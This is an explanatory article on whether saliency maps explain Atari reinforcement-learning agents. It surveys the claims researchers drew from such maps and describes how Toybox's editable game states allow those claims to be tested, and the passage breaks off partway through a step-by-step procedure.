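# Testing Atari saliency maps by altering the game: Toybox experiments and the replies to them

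## Atari agents, saliency maps and the explanations drawn from them

A saliency map is a heat map over an input image that shows how strongly each region affects a neural network's output. Researchers first drew such maps for networks that classify photographs, and later for agents that learn to play Atari 2600 video games. A bright patch over a gap in a wall of bricks can look like evidence of the agent's strategy, and many papers have based explanations on such patterns. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 such claims. They tested three hypotheses with Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose internal state an experimenter can edit, and concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations of an agent's behavior but cannot establish them alone.

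### From the screen to an action

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent improves at a task by acting, receiving rewards and adjusting its behavior. Atari games became a standard test for reinforcement learning through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that emulates the original games. The agent's only description of the game is the screen image; it isn't given the ball's coordinates or a list of the remaining bricks. During training it also receives a reward, usually the change in the game's score.

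Researchers usually feed the network a stack of the last four frames, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which comes to 28,224 numbers. A single frame would leave out motion, since a still picture of a ball gives its position and not its direction. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, pick out local patterns. Further layers combine these, and the network ends in two outputs. The "actor" output is a list of scores, one for each available action. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

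$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$, and the agent draws its next action from the resulting probabilities. The "critic" output is a single number, the value estimate $V$, which forecasts the reward still to come, counting later rewards for less. With the discount factor of 0.99 per step that Atrey and colleagues used, a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of a point now.

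Three training algorithms recur in the Toybox experiments. A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains the actor and critic outputs together, making an action more probable when the reward that followed exceeded the critic's forecast and less probable when it fell short. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also trains both outputs but limits how far one update can shift the action probabilities. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the discounted reward expected after taking it. It has no actor, so the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value.

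Atrey and colleagues tested saliency maps on A2C agents, which they trained for 40 million iterations using the convolutional network from the original DQN work. They call the choice of model arbitrary because they were evaluating a way of explaining agents rather than the agents themselves.

### Breakout and Amidar

In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play. The ball bounces off the paddle, the side walls, the ceiling and a wall of bricks near the top. Each brick it hits disappears and adds points, and bricks in the higher rows are worth more. A ball that gets past the paddle is lost.

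Clearing a whole column of bricks opens a tunnel through the wall. The ball can pass through it into the space above, where it bounces between the ceiling and the top row, removing many bricks without the paddle having to hit it. This scores many points, so a capable agent might be expected to try to make a tunnel.

Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man. The player moves along a lattice of lines and colours them in. Colouring all the lines around a rectangle fills it, and filling every rectangle completes the level. According to the manual for Parker Brothers' Atari 2600 version, the player is a gorilla chased by warriors, and on the next screen a paint roller chased by pigs. Touching an enemy kills the player. Atrey and colleagues tracked five enemies in their version.

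Amidar also has a jump button, which in the arcade original makes the enemies jump, rather than the player, so that the player can walk underneath them. The player can use it up to three times before a new level or a lost life resets the count. The enemies in that version follow fixed rules of movement, so a player who repeats the same moves meets them in the same places.

The game also draws the current score on the screen. An agent has no obvious need for it, since the reward arrives separately as a number during training. But the digits are pixels like any others and change whenever the agent makes progress, so a network can use them.

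### Three ways to draw a map

The methods used to make the maps under test differ in what they change, but all of them change some pixels, or calculate the effect of changing them, and record how much the network's output changes.

Jacobian saliency uses the smallest possible change. For each pixel $x_i$ in the input stack, it takes the gradient of an output with respect to that pixel. For the logit of action $a$ this gives

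$$S_J(i) = \left|\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A large value means that a tiny change in the pixel's brightness would change the logit a lot. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) brought the method to Atari agents in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their network had one branch for the value of a situation and another for the advantage of each action, meaning how much better that action is than the policy's average. They took gradients of those two outputs, whereas Atrey and colleagues took gradients of logits. In the racing game Enduro, the value branch responded to the horizon, where new cars appear, and to the displayed score. The advantage branch responded mainly when a car was right in front.

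Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found Jacobian maps hard to interpret and offered a reason. Moving an image along the gradient tends to produce a picture unlike any real frame, so the change being measured may have no physical meaning. Their alternative, perturbation saliency, blurs a small region instead. If $I$ is the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of the whole frame and $M$ a mask that is close to 1 at location $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

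$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The frame stays sharp everywhere except around $(i,j)$. If the ball happens to be there, its pixels spread out and its position becomes uncertain. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the logits, or half the squared change in the value estimate:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z(I) - z(I')\rVert^2 \qquad S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

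Greydanus and colleagues computed saliency at every fifth pixel in each direction to save time, then scaled the result up to the full screen. They coloured the actor's map blue and the critic's red.

Breakout has four actions: do nothing, serve, right and left. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the logits for a frame are (1.0, 0.0, 2.0, 0.5) in that order, and that blurring the ball changes them to (1.0, 0.0, 1.2, 1.1). The differences are 0, 0, 0.8 and −0.6. Their squares add up to 1.00, and the saliency at the ball is half that, 0.50. Blurring a far corner of the wall lowers only the logit for "right", from 2.0 to 1.9. The saliency there is 0.005, so the ball is a hundred times brighter than the corner on the map.

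In this example, where the saliency is 0.50, the probability of going right falls from 58% to 33%, but "right" is still the most likely action. The saliency doesn't show the direction of the change, because squaring removes the signs. If a blur had raised all four logits by 0.5, the saliency would again be 0.50, although the softmax probabilities would not have changed. A bright region therefore shows that blurring it changes the logits, but not necessarily what the agent does.

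Dark regions can also be misleading. The agents in this work used A3C, an asynchronous relative of A2C, and took one frame at a time while carrying a memory forward from earlier frames. The formula blurs only the current frame, so an object can look unimportant because the network's memory already holds the relevant information.

Object saliency works with whole objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, located objects by template matching, which slides a small reference picture across the screen and looks for the best fit. They then painted one object over with the background colour and compared Q-values:

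$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Here $s$ is the original screen and $s_o$ the screen without the object. This measure keeps its sign, so $w$ is positive when the object's presence raises the expected reward, as with a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, and negative when its presence lowers it. An A2C network has no Q-values, so the comparison has to use another output. Atrey and colleagues describe saliency maps in general as differences in logits.

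Iyer and colleagues hoped that ordinary viewers could read these maps. They showed 40 participants clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent and asked whether a set of object maps came from the same clip. The participants were right 61.0% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Those who answered "match" then had to explain Pac-Man's movements in terms of goals such as eating pellets or avoiding a ghost, so the task itself asked them to infer motives from the maps.

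The Toybox tests examined Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency, which date from 2015 to 2018. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes other methods, including some that build saliency maps by combining the network's internal feature maps, without changing the input. The Toybox results may not apply to these other methods.

### What it takes to get from a bright patch to a tunnel strategy

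The best-known explanation of an Atari agent's behaviour comes from the DQN work, which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2015. They suggested that the agent learns to dig tunnels in Breakout. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a post announcing the paper, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) wrote that the agent first dug through one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind, a strategy they called "surprisingly far-sighted". This explanation combines a description of play with a guess about foresight, and it did not come from a saliency map.

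Greydanus and colleagues looked for the tunneling strategy in their perturbation maps. They expected possible tunnel sites to become salient early in the game and stay salient. In one sequence, however, the critic's map showed fairly little saliency, then 20 frames later it lit up at the far left of the wall and stayed lit for the next 70 frames. They concluded that the agent enters and leaves a "tunneling mode" within a single frame.

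This reading is natural and may be right, but it contains three separate claims: that the pixels at the left of the wall affect the network's output, that the network represents a tunnel there rather than some other feature of the same pixels, and that this representation makes the agent send the ball that way. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating such explanations in roughly this form: a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Breakout, the explanation would be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel, and as a result it moves the paddle to hit the ball toward the tunnel.

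A saliency map is direct evidence only for the claim that the pixels affect the output, and there is decent evidence that perturbation saliency maps get this right. Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer beforehand. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen that encoded the move an expert agent was most likely to make, and trained agents to predict the expert's moves. Control agents got random hints. Both groups reached human-level scores or better, and the experimenters could not tell them apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps distinguished them in all three games tested.

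The maps also helped the 31 students the group surveyed. After watching plain video of two Breakout agents, 48.4% picked the hint-reading agent as the one with the more robust strategy. That share fell to 25.8% when saliency was added to the video. This is a real use for a map, but an easy case, because a hint pixel has no meaning in the game except what the experimenters gave it.

A patch of missing bricks in Breakout can be described in many ways. The network might represent it as "a tunnel", as "the left-hand corner is empty", or just as a picture that tends to come before a run of points. A network with a general concept of a tunnel should also respond to one in the middle of the wall or on the right, while a network that has only learned about the left corner need not. Both could give the same saliency map on a frame with the tunnel at the left.

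The red patch also does not establish the claim about behaviour, because it appeared in the critic's map. The critic predicts reward, and the actor alone chooses the moves during play. If the critic has learned that points follow when the left side opens up, it will be sensitive to those bricks whether or not the actor is aiming at them. The actor and critic share most of one network, so a link between their outputs is plausible, but the map does not demonstrate it.

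A Breakout agent could also dig a tunnel without aiming, by repeating memorised moves that open the same column every time. Wang and colleagues note that, because Atari games are deterministic, an agent that always starts from the same position could do well by remembering a sequence of actions. Greydanus and colleagues similarly concluded that their Pong agent, which won with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return, was executing a precise series of moves that exploited the game's determinism. In ordinary play, the tunnel, the left corner and the memorised moves all occur together, so more maps from ordinary play will not show which one explains the agent's behaviour.

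## What researchers inferred from saliency maps: a survey of 46 claims

Few researchers who used saliency maps to explain Atari agents tested their explanations. Atrey and colleagues quantified this by surveying work that cited the papers that first described four kinds of map. Of the 90 papers they found, 11 used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, and these made 46 claims in total. The survey's appendix quotes each claim and records whether it gives a reason for the behaviour and whether it comes with an experiment.

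Three of the four kinds are Jacobian, perturbation and object saliency. The fourth, attention saliency, comes from agents whose networks compute a map as part of choosing an action. In the agent that Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, the network gives each location in the processed image a weight $A_{ij}$. The weights add up to 1, and only a weighted sum goes on to the part that picks the action:

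$$a_c = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ijc}$$

Here $V_{ijc}$ is the value of feature $c$ at location $(i,j)$. A location with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, so an attention map records a step in the network's computation. It doesn't show how the network uses information from the locations it attends to. Atrey and colleagues left out several other mapping methods that work only with particular models.

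| Number of claims | Jacobian | Perturbation | Object | Attention | All maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the survey | 21 | 11 | 5 | 9 | 46 |
| That propose an explanation | 19 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 40 |
| That come with further evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

In all 46 claims, researchers treat a salient region as something the agent is focusing on. In 40 (87%), they also propose an explanation, which they either had in mind beforehand or formed after seeing the map. Three of the 46 claims (7%) come with further experimental evidence.

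### Five claims and their testable parts

In Seaquest the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers and has to surface before the oxygen runs out. Shooting an enemy earns points immediately, while rescuing divers earns points only when the player surfaces with six of them. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, wrote under a Jacobian map that a diver was noticed but "misunderstood as an enemy and being shot at". The map can show that the diver's pixels affected the network's output, and a recording can show that the agent fired. An experimenter could test whether the agent treats divers as enemies by replacing the diver with an enemy and comparing how often the agent fires. Replacing the diver with empty water would be a useful control, since an agent that shoots all the time will sometimes shoot at a diver.

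Counting shots wouldn't settle whether the agent "misunderstood" anything. Zahavy and colleagues also reported that the agent's value estimates didn't rise when a diver was available or on board, and that it never collected more than two divers. This suggests that the agent hadn't learned what divers are worth, which is a weaker claim than saying it mistook them for enemies.

The racing game Enduro gives the player a number of cars to overtake each day. *Learn to Interpret Atari Agents*, a 2018 paper by Zhao Yang and colleagues, claims that the agent "celebrates in advance", in a passage quoted by Atrey and colleagues. When 13 cars remain, one of the agent's saliency maps shifts from the cars to the on-screen counter. Celebration is hard to test, but an experimenter could display "13" with a hundred cars still to pass and see whether the map shifts and the driving changes. The paper also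 claims that the agent recognises dawn by the light grey sky and orange mountains, and prepares for the new race. This claim is easier to check, since painting those colours over a frame from another time of day would test it directly.

The Pong agent that Greydanus and colleagues studied beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a winning shot they call a "kill shot". After watching it play, they first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top, but they changed their minds when they saw the saliency maps. As the agent lined up the shot, saliency was on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball, and after the shot it was entirely on the ball. They took this as evidence that the agent had memorised its moves and overfitted to one opponent.

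The appendix records no test of that explanation, but an experimenter could run one by moving the ball slightly as it approached. If the agent was replaying memorised moves, it should often miss. If instead the ball looked unimportant only because the agent's memory already held its path, the agent might adjust and return it.

Dmitry Nikulin and colleagues (2019) gave different explanations for two versions of their Breakout agent. In one version, attention settled on the end of a tunnel as soon as it was complete, which suggested to them that the agent saw shooting through it as a good strategy. In the other, attention stayed on the upper part of the screen after several bricks had been knocked out. They speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and aimed at places it had already hit. A wall with a shallow dent on one side and a finished tunnel on the other could distinguish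 between these explanations, because only an agent that recognises tunnels has a reason to prefer the tunnel.

Zahavy and colleagues came closest to designing their own test. They suspected that the networks had overfitted to the score pixels, which were salient in their maps of several games. In Breakout, the best agents of the time got about 450 of the 896 possible points. The first wall is worth 448, and the second looks the same except for the displayed score. The researchers suggested training an agent that couldn't see the score, but left this for later work.

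### The claims that came with a test

Two of the three tested claims come from *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (Annasamy and Sycara, 2018). The paper's agent compresses the screen to 256 numbers and compares the result with 20 stored "keys" for each action. Each key has a fixed return between −25 and 25. The action's Q-value is the average of these returns, weighted by how well the screen matches each key. A decoder can turn a key back into an image, which roughly shows the situations in which the agent expects, say, 25 points from going right.

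For Ms. Pac-Man, the decoded images had yellow blobs in many different places, and Annasamy and Sycara suspected that the agent had memorised Pac-Man's positions. The images alone were weak evidence. Choosing actions by similarity to them matched the agent's own choices at most about 31% of the time, compared with 11% for random choice. They would have read a match rate of 80–90% as a sign of memorisation.

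The researchers altered the game by placing an extra pellet next to a route the agent had followed in training, but the agent passed it by and made its usual moves. In Space Invaders, the agent tended to shoot from the far left, which worked against the roughly triangular formation it had met in training. When the researchers inverted the triangle, the agent still shot from the left and failed to clear the aliens. This weakness did not show in the agent's training scores. After 10 million frames, it averaged 6,132 points in Ms. Pac-Man, compared with 2,251 for a standard double DQN.

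These were a few hand-made examples, reported without trial counts, and an agent might ignore one pellet for reasons other than memorisation. But if the agent had eaten the pellet, that would have been evidence against memorisation.

The other tested claim is about oxygen in Seaquest. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a model to generate game screens and searched it for screens where the agent gave a chosen action a high Q-value. They found screens with little oxygen for every action, although going up is the only sensible one when oxygen is low. They inferred that the agent hadn't learned the importance of surfacing. When they then let the agent play several games, it died mainly of suffocation, not collisions.

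None of these three hypotheses started from a saliency map in the usual sense. Annasamy and Sycara's came from decoded keys, which the survey counts as object saliency. Rupprecht and colleagues call their approach "fundamentally different" from saliency methods, but the survey counts it as perturbation saliency. If the survey counted only saliency maps in the usual sense, the last row of the table would contain only zeros.

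The survey also missed a test by Mott and colleagues of whether what their agent attended to influenced its actions or was only correlated with them. They pasted a fish into Seaquest's screen image so that it came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved toward it, fired and turned away. The fish existed only in the image, so the game program couldn't register a hit and the fish remained. The agent then turned back and fired again. This is a single illustrated sequence, but it suggests that the agent could respond to an object in an unfamiliar place, which the Ms. Pac-Man agent had failed to do.

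### Three pitfalls and a template

Subjectivity is the first pitfall Atrey and colleagues saw in these papers. No saliency method defines "aiming", so two people can disagree about whether a map shows it, with no measurement to settle the question. Image classification has a similar problem. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus there on what the maps are for, and points out that "Why husky?" is a different question from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". Similarly, an explanation of why a Seaquest agent fired at a diver may not explain why it fired instead of picking the diver up.

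Unfalsifiability is the problem with the diver claim: Atrey and colleagues can't see what observation would show that the agent had not "misunderstood".

The remaining pitfall is cognitive bias. People learn a video game by sorting what they see into kinds of objects and working out what causes what. Researchers who know the game may therefore assume that a bright patch on the ball means the network represents a ball, and that bright patches on the ball and the bricks mean it has a plan connecting them. This bias is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure it.

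Saliency maps that convey why an agent acts should help people predict its next move. When Iyer and colleagues tested this with Ms. Pac-Man, viewers with object maps predicted correctly 58.0% of the time and a control group 56.5%, a difference that was not significant. In image classification, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found widely varying effects on people's performance.

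Written out, the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend for explanations is:

$$\{X\}\ \text{is salient} \implies \text{the agent has learned}\ \{R\}\ \text{resulting in}\ \{B\}$$

$X$ is a set of concepts that a person can recognise on the screen, such as bricks or enemies. $R$ is a representation that the network computes from the pixels, and $B$ is a pattern of actions over many frames. The arrow marks a hypothesis, since $X$ can be salient without $R$ being true. The diver claim could be rewritten like this:

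> Divers are salient, so the agent has learned to treat them like enemies and fires at a diver as often as at an enemy in the same position.

If, to use made-up numbers, the agent fired in 80 of 100 trials with an enemy ahead, 78 with a diver and 15 with empty water, the claim would pass its test. If the figure for divers were 20, the claim would be false, however bright the diver was on the map. Even a pass wouldn't prove $R$, because the agent might fire at anything that moves across the screen. The template is useful mainly because it makes researchers commit to a behaviour they can measure. Atrey and colleagues used it for their own tests in Breakout and Amidar.

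### How much weight the counts can bear

The 7% figure depends largely on a few papers. Yang and colleagues made 17 of the 46 claims and Greydanus and colleagues made 8, together more than half. Without Yang's paper, the tested share would be 3 of 29, or 10%. Of the 11 papers, 2 tested at least one of their listed claims.

Atrey and colleagues selected papers that used saliency maps as evidence, so their survey shows how researchers support claims based on those maps. It can't show how common these claims are in reinforcement learning, or how many of the untested ones are wrong.

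They also coded the claims themselves and report no measure of agreement between coders. The survey contains some slips. The main text uses the score-pixel claim as an example of an explanation, while the appendix marks it as offering none. The appendix lists a claim about an agent that turns and shoots at targets under Breakout, a game without turning or shooting. It also describes all the claims as concerning Atari games, but one comes from a paper on CarRacing, a driving task with continuous controls. These slips don't change the overall result, and adding Mott and colleagues' fish would only bring the number of tested claims to four.

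Searching by citation also left gaps. The 11 papers don't include *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019), which makes the same kind of inference as they do but words it more cautiously. It used Grad-CAM, which builds a map from the network's internal feature maps. It reports no strong activation on Seaquest's oxygen bar and suggests that the agent may never have connected an emptying bar with the end of the episode.

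### Practice since the survey

The survey covers work up to 2019, and Atrey and colleagues presented it at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2020. No later count of the same kind appears to exist. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 32 works on saliency maps, most with experiments on Atari games, and refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis. So the criticism is well known, but it is less clear that researchers now test more of their claims.

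At least some papers have continued to draw conclusions from saliency maps without testing them. *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes a map of a Seaquest agent that highlights one fish much more than two others. It concludes that the agent has memorised its behaviour and could hardly react if the fish suddenly swam diagonally across the screen. Making the fish do so would be a good experiment, but the paper presents the agent's failure to react as something the map already shows.

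*Action Q-Transformer* (2023) found that its Seaquest agent attended to the oxygen gauge only when oxygen was running out, and inferred that agents "correctly recognize the need to replenish oxygen". The 2020 paper also found some saliency on the gauge, in noisy maps of the value output, but its agent never learned to surface, so saliency there is weak evidence that an agent will surface.

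## Changing the game state instead of the pixels: Toybox and the logic of the test

A simple way to test whether a Breakout agent recognises tunnels is to put one somewhere else in the wall and see what changes. Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) explain in *TOYBOX* why ALE made this impractical. ALE gives researchers either a picture of 160 by 210 pixels or the console's memory, which is 1,024 unlabelled bits. ALE's designers worked out where the games store the score, but not which bits hold the ball's position or a particular brick. Anyone who wanted to move a tunnel would first have to find those bits by trial and error, game by game. A later project, HackAtari, did this.

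Painting a tunnel onto the picture is easier, but the game would still contain the old wall, so the ball would bounce off bricks the agent couldn't see. The fish that Mott and colleagues pasted into Seaquest had the same problem.

### Three games with an editable state

Foley and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Smith College, got around this by rewriting the games. Toybox reimplements Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders in the programming language Rust, with a Python interface. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) say in *TOYBOX*, a longer paper with the same short title, that they chose these three to cover different genres: a paddle game, a maze and a shooter.

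Every Toybox game keeps its data in two structures. Config holds what the game normally sets once, at the start of an episode, such as the list of enemies in Amidar. State holds whatever can change from one frame to the next, such as the position of the ball. When a field appears in both, Config stores the initial value, needed for a restart, and State stores the current one, according to Toybox's programming guide, *Developing New Games*.

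Toybox can export either structure as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields and values, and can rebuild the game from an edited version. An experimenter can therefore pause a game at any frame, export its state, change it and resume play. None of this requires writing Rust or recompiling the game.

Toybox also works through OpenAI Gym, a common Python interface between agents and environments. Toybox's wrappers imitate ALE's, so a researcher can swap Toybox into an existing training program, as long as the program shrinks the images and converts them to greyscale in the same way.

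Tosch and colleagues published the code for one edit, which replaces Amidar's five enemies with five that chase the player. It works like this:

1. The experimenter's script gets the game's Config from Toybox as JSON.
2. It empties the list called `enemies`, which deletes all five.
3. It adds five entries of the type `EnemyTargetPlayer`. Each gives a starting position and a direction (right), and leaves the field `player_seen` empty because the enemy hasn't seen the player yet.
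4. It sends the edited Config back to Toybox and resets the game, so that the next episode begins with the new enemies.
5. The trained agent plays 30 trials, and the script logs the game at every step until the player dies or the time runs out.

The agent's network stays the same throughout. To edit a game in progress, the experimenter changes State and resumes without a reset. For example, a script can create a nearly complete tunnel in Breakout by removing all but one of the bricks in a column. Tosch and colleagues needed fewer than 200 lines of code for each experiment, excluding the code that loads the agents.

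### How close the copies are to the originals

Agents train on tens of millions of frames, so a slow copy would be of little use. Tosch and colleagues timed both systems on a MacBook Air, averaging over 30 trials of 10,000 steps. The figures are thousands of frames per second:

| Game | ALE, raw | Toybox, raw | ALE through Gym | Toybox through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
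| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Gym slows both systems by about 95%, so Toybox's lead is smaller in ordinary use. At these rates, 50 million frames of Breakout take about 4.1 hours in ALE and 1.9 hours in Toybox, not counting the network's computing time.

Showing that the copies behave like the originals is harder. The source code of the Atari games isn't available, and the informal descriptions contain errors. For instance, the Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist. Researchers also disagree about how many points a wall is worth. Foley and colleagues give 432, whereas Zahavy and colleagues gave 448. Much of an Atari game's behaviour also comes from the console's hardware and from lookup tables, so Foley and colleagues did not try to reproduce its physics exactly, bugs included. They aimed for a copy that people couldn't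 tell from the original, and they describe the images from the two versions as nearly indistinguishable.

Tosch and colleagues didn't think human judgement was enough, because people and neural networks are confused by different things, so they compared the scores of trained agents in ALE and Toybox. For each game, they trained ten agents from different random seeds with each of A2C, PPO and ACKTR (a relative of A2C with a different update rule). Training lasted 50 million steps, and each agent then played 30 games. They found the scores "sufficiently similar" in ALE and Toybox, with roughly the same ranking of agents. One ACKTR seed in Breakout produced an agent that averaged less than 2 points in every trial.

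They don't define how similar is similar enough. More importantly for saliency maps, two agents with equal scores may depend on different parts of the screen, so applying a finding about Toybox agents to agents trained in ALE requires a further assumption.

The comparison also doesn't cover Space Invaders properly. Toybox has only the first level, while in ALE the agents went on to later levels, which vary a lot.

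Toybox's Breakout and Space Invaders contain some randomness, whereas Amidar is deterministic in both Toybox and ALE. Atrey and colleagues call both Breakout and Amidar deterministic, which seems to conflict with this account of Toybox's Breakout. The randomness can't affect a saliency map of a single frozen frame, but because of it, anyone comparing what happens after an edit in Breakout should run the game many times. The two systems also draw frames differently. The Atari console can't draw every moving object on every frame, so an Amidar picture from ALE may lack an enemy that is still in the game.

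For experiments, the most important departure from normal play concerns how Amidar's enemies move. By default, Toybox moves them according to a lookup table of each enemy's position at each moment, as the original game appears to do. If an experimenter moves an enemy, it therefore "teleports" back to its listed position at the next step. To make the change last, the experimenter has to give the enemies a rule that calculates their next position from their current one. Toybox includes such rules, but an agent trained with the lookup table has never encountered enemies that follow them.

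Moving the enemy for only one frame causes a problem if the agent's input is the last four frames. The enemy would appear in its new position in one frame and along its old route in the other three, unless the experimenter redraws all four.

Anyone who wants to repeat the experiments will also need old software. According to its README, Toybox works only with Python 3.6 and 3.7. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists the last change to the main repository as April 2022.

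### From game state to behaviour

Atrey and colleagues describe an agent and its game with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means that changing one thing can change the next:

$$\text{game state} \rightarrow \text{pixels} \rightarrow \text{logits} \rightarrow \text{action} \rightarrow \text{behaviour}$$

The game program draws the pixels from the game state, and the agent's actions over many frames make up its behaviour. Each action affects the next game state, so the process repeats. Atrey and colleagues' model of this process for Breakout replaces "game state" with the game's separate variables and splits the network's output into action logits and a value estimate.

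Let $s$ be the game state, $F$ the process that draws the picture, and $f$ the network. A saliency method makes a change $M$ to the finished picture and compares

$$f(F(s)) \quad \text{with} \quad f(M(F(s)))$$

An experimenter using Toybox changes the state to $s'$ and lets the program draw it:

$$f(F(s)) \quad \text{with} \quad f(F(s'))$$

Perturbation saliency can turn the ball in Breakout into a smudge. The game never produces such an image, so the network was never trained to respond sensibly to one. The logits may therefore change partly because the image is strange, and not only because it has lost information about the ball. With Toybox, the experimenter can instead move the ball in the game state, and Toybox draws an ordinary ball in the new position.

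This advantage is small for some edits. Atrey and colleagues concede that they could have shifted the bricks in Breakout by moving pixels in an ordinary screenshot. For a single frame, careful pixel editing would give the network the same picture. Editing the state matters more when the game continues, because the ball then bounces off the bricks in their new places.

To test a saliency map, the experimenter edits the game state to create a new situation, and the saliency method then alters the pixels of the new picture to draw its map. Toybox therefore doesn't solve the problem that a blurred ball looks unnatural, which affects the maps both before and after the edit. But it lets the experimenter check whether the map stays consistent when the situation changes in a way that shouldn't matter.

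### Distortion, semantics-preserving and fat-hand interventions

To decide which changes shouldn't matter, Atrey and colleagues divide interventions into three classes by what they alter. A "semantic concept" here is something a person would name on the screen, such as a tunnel or an enemy.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Blurring the ball in Breakout |
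| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the wall, ball and paddle in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes unintentionally | Moving the player in Amidar to bring it closer to one enemy, which also changes its distance from the others |

"Fat-hand" comes from the literature on causal modelling. The image is of a hand too big to press one key without pressing its neighbours.

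How an edit is classified depends on the claim being tested. Suppose an experimenter shifts the bricks in Breakout to the left and leaves the ball and paddle where they are. The tunnel stays intact, so the edit is semantics-preserving for the claim that the agent recognises tunnels. But the edit also changes the shot from the paddle to the tunnel, so it is fat-handed for a claim about aiming. Mirroring the wall, ball and paddle together keeps the shot the same, except that left and right are swapped. An agent that treated both sides alike would swap its logits for the left and right actions. That swap alone wouldn't change perturbation saliency, which sums the squared changes in the logits over all actions.

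The classes don't cover every useful experiment. Replacing a diver in Seaquest with an enemy changes the pixels, the state and the concept, as a fat-hand intervention does, but here the experimenter means to change the concept, and the risk is changing something else as well. An experimenter can also change the state without changing the picture. Reversing the ball's direction leaves the current frame the same, so no saliency map can differ until the ball has moved.

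### States that ordinary play never reaches

An image can follow all the game's drawing rules and still show a situation that never occurs in play. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such cases mean for testing agents. Their group, which shared members with the Toybox team, had built Intervenidar, an editable version of Amidar.

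They call a state reachable if some way of playing from the normal start leads to it with more than a tiny probability. The states that the agent meets when it plays as it has learned to play are "on-policy". The remaining states fall into two groups:

$$S_{\text{off-policy}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on-policy}} \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

The symbol $\setminus$ means "without". $S$ includes only states from which the game's rules determine what can happen next, so a screen of random pixels doesn't count as an unreachable state.

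Witty and colleagues' main example is an Amidar game that starts with one line already coloured in. This can't happen in a normal game, because the player hasn't moved yet. But the rules still apply and the player is, if anything, closer to finishing the level, so a person who knew the game would carry on as usual.

Some of the nearly complete tunnels in Breakout are also unreachable. The ball can clear a column from below until only the top brick is left, but it can't leave only the bottom brick if the rest of the wall is intact, because it has no way to reach the bricks above. A finished tunnel on the right is reachable by digging there, though it may be off-policy for an agent that always digs on the left.

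Replacing Amidar's enemies, which move according to a lookup table, with ones that chase the player goes further than either example because it changes the rules of the game. Witty and colleagues regard such changes as a transfer learning problem, in which a skill has to carry over to a different task.

Foley and colleagues grant that if an agent will only play the game it trained on, there is nothing wrong with fitting its policy to that game. Failing in an unreachable state doesn't make the agent worse at Breakout, but it does count against the claim that the agent has a general concept of a tunnel, since that claim is about more than scoring well.

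Witty and colleagues see an advantage in unreachable states, which are certain to be new to the agent. An agent plays differently early in training, so it may already have met many states that are off-policy for the finished agent, and an evaluator without the training records can't tell which.

On the other hand, the network may react to an unreachable state simply because it is unfamiliar, and the same objection applies to the blurred ball. A reachable edit, such as a mirrored tunnel, therefore seems the better starting point for testing what a saliency map means. If the saliency changes after such an edit, the change is harder to attribute to an impossible picture.

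### The test, step by step

With these distinctions in place, the procedure for testing a saliency-based explanation is fairly short:

1. Write the explanation in Atrey and colleagues' form, as in their Breakout example about bricks and tunnels.
2. Choose an edit to the game state that preserves the concept, such as shifting the wall sideways, and write down what the saliency should do if the explanation is right.
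3. Let the trained agent play until a suitable frame, then pause the game and export its state.
4. Draw a saliency map for the unaltered state.
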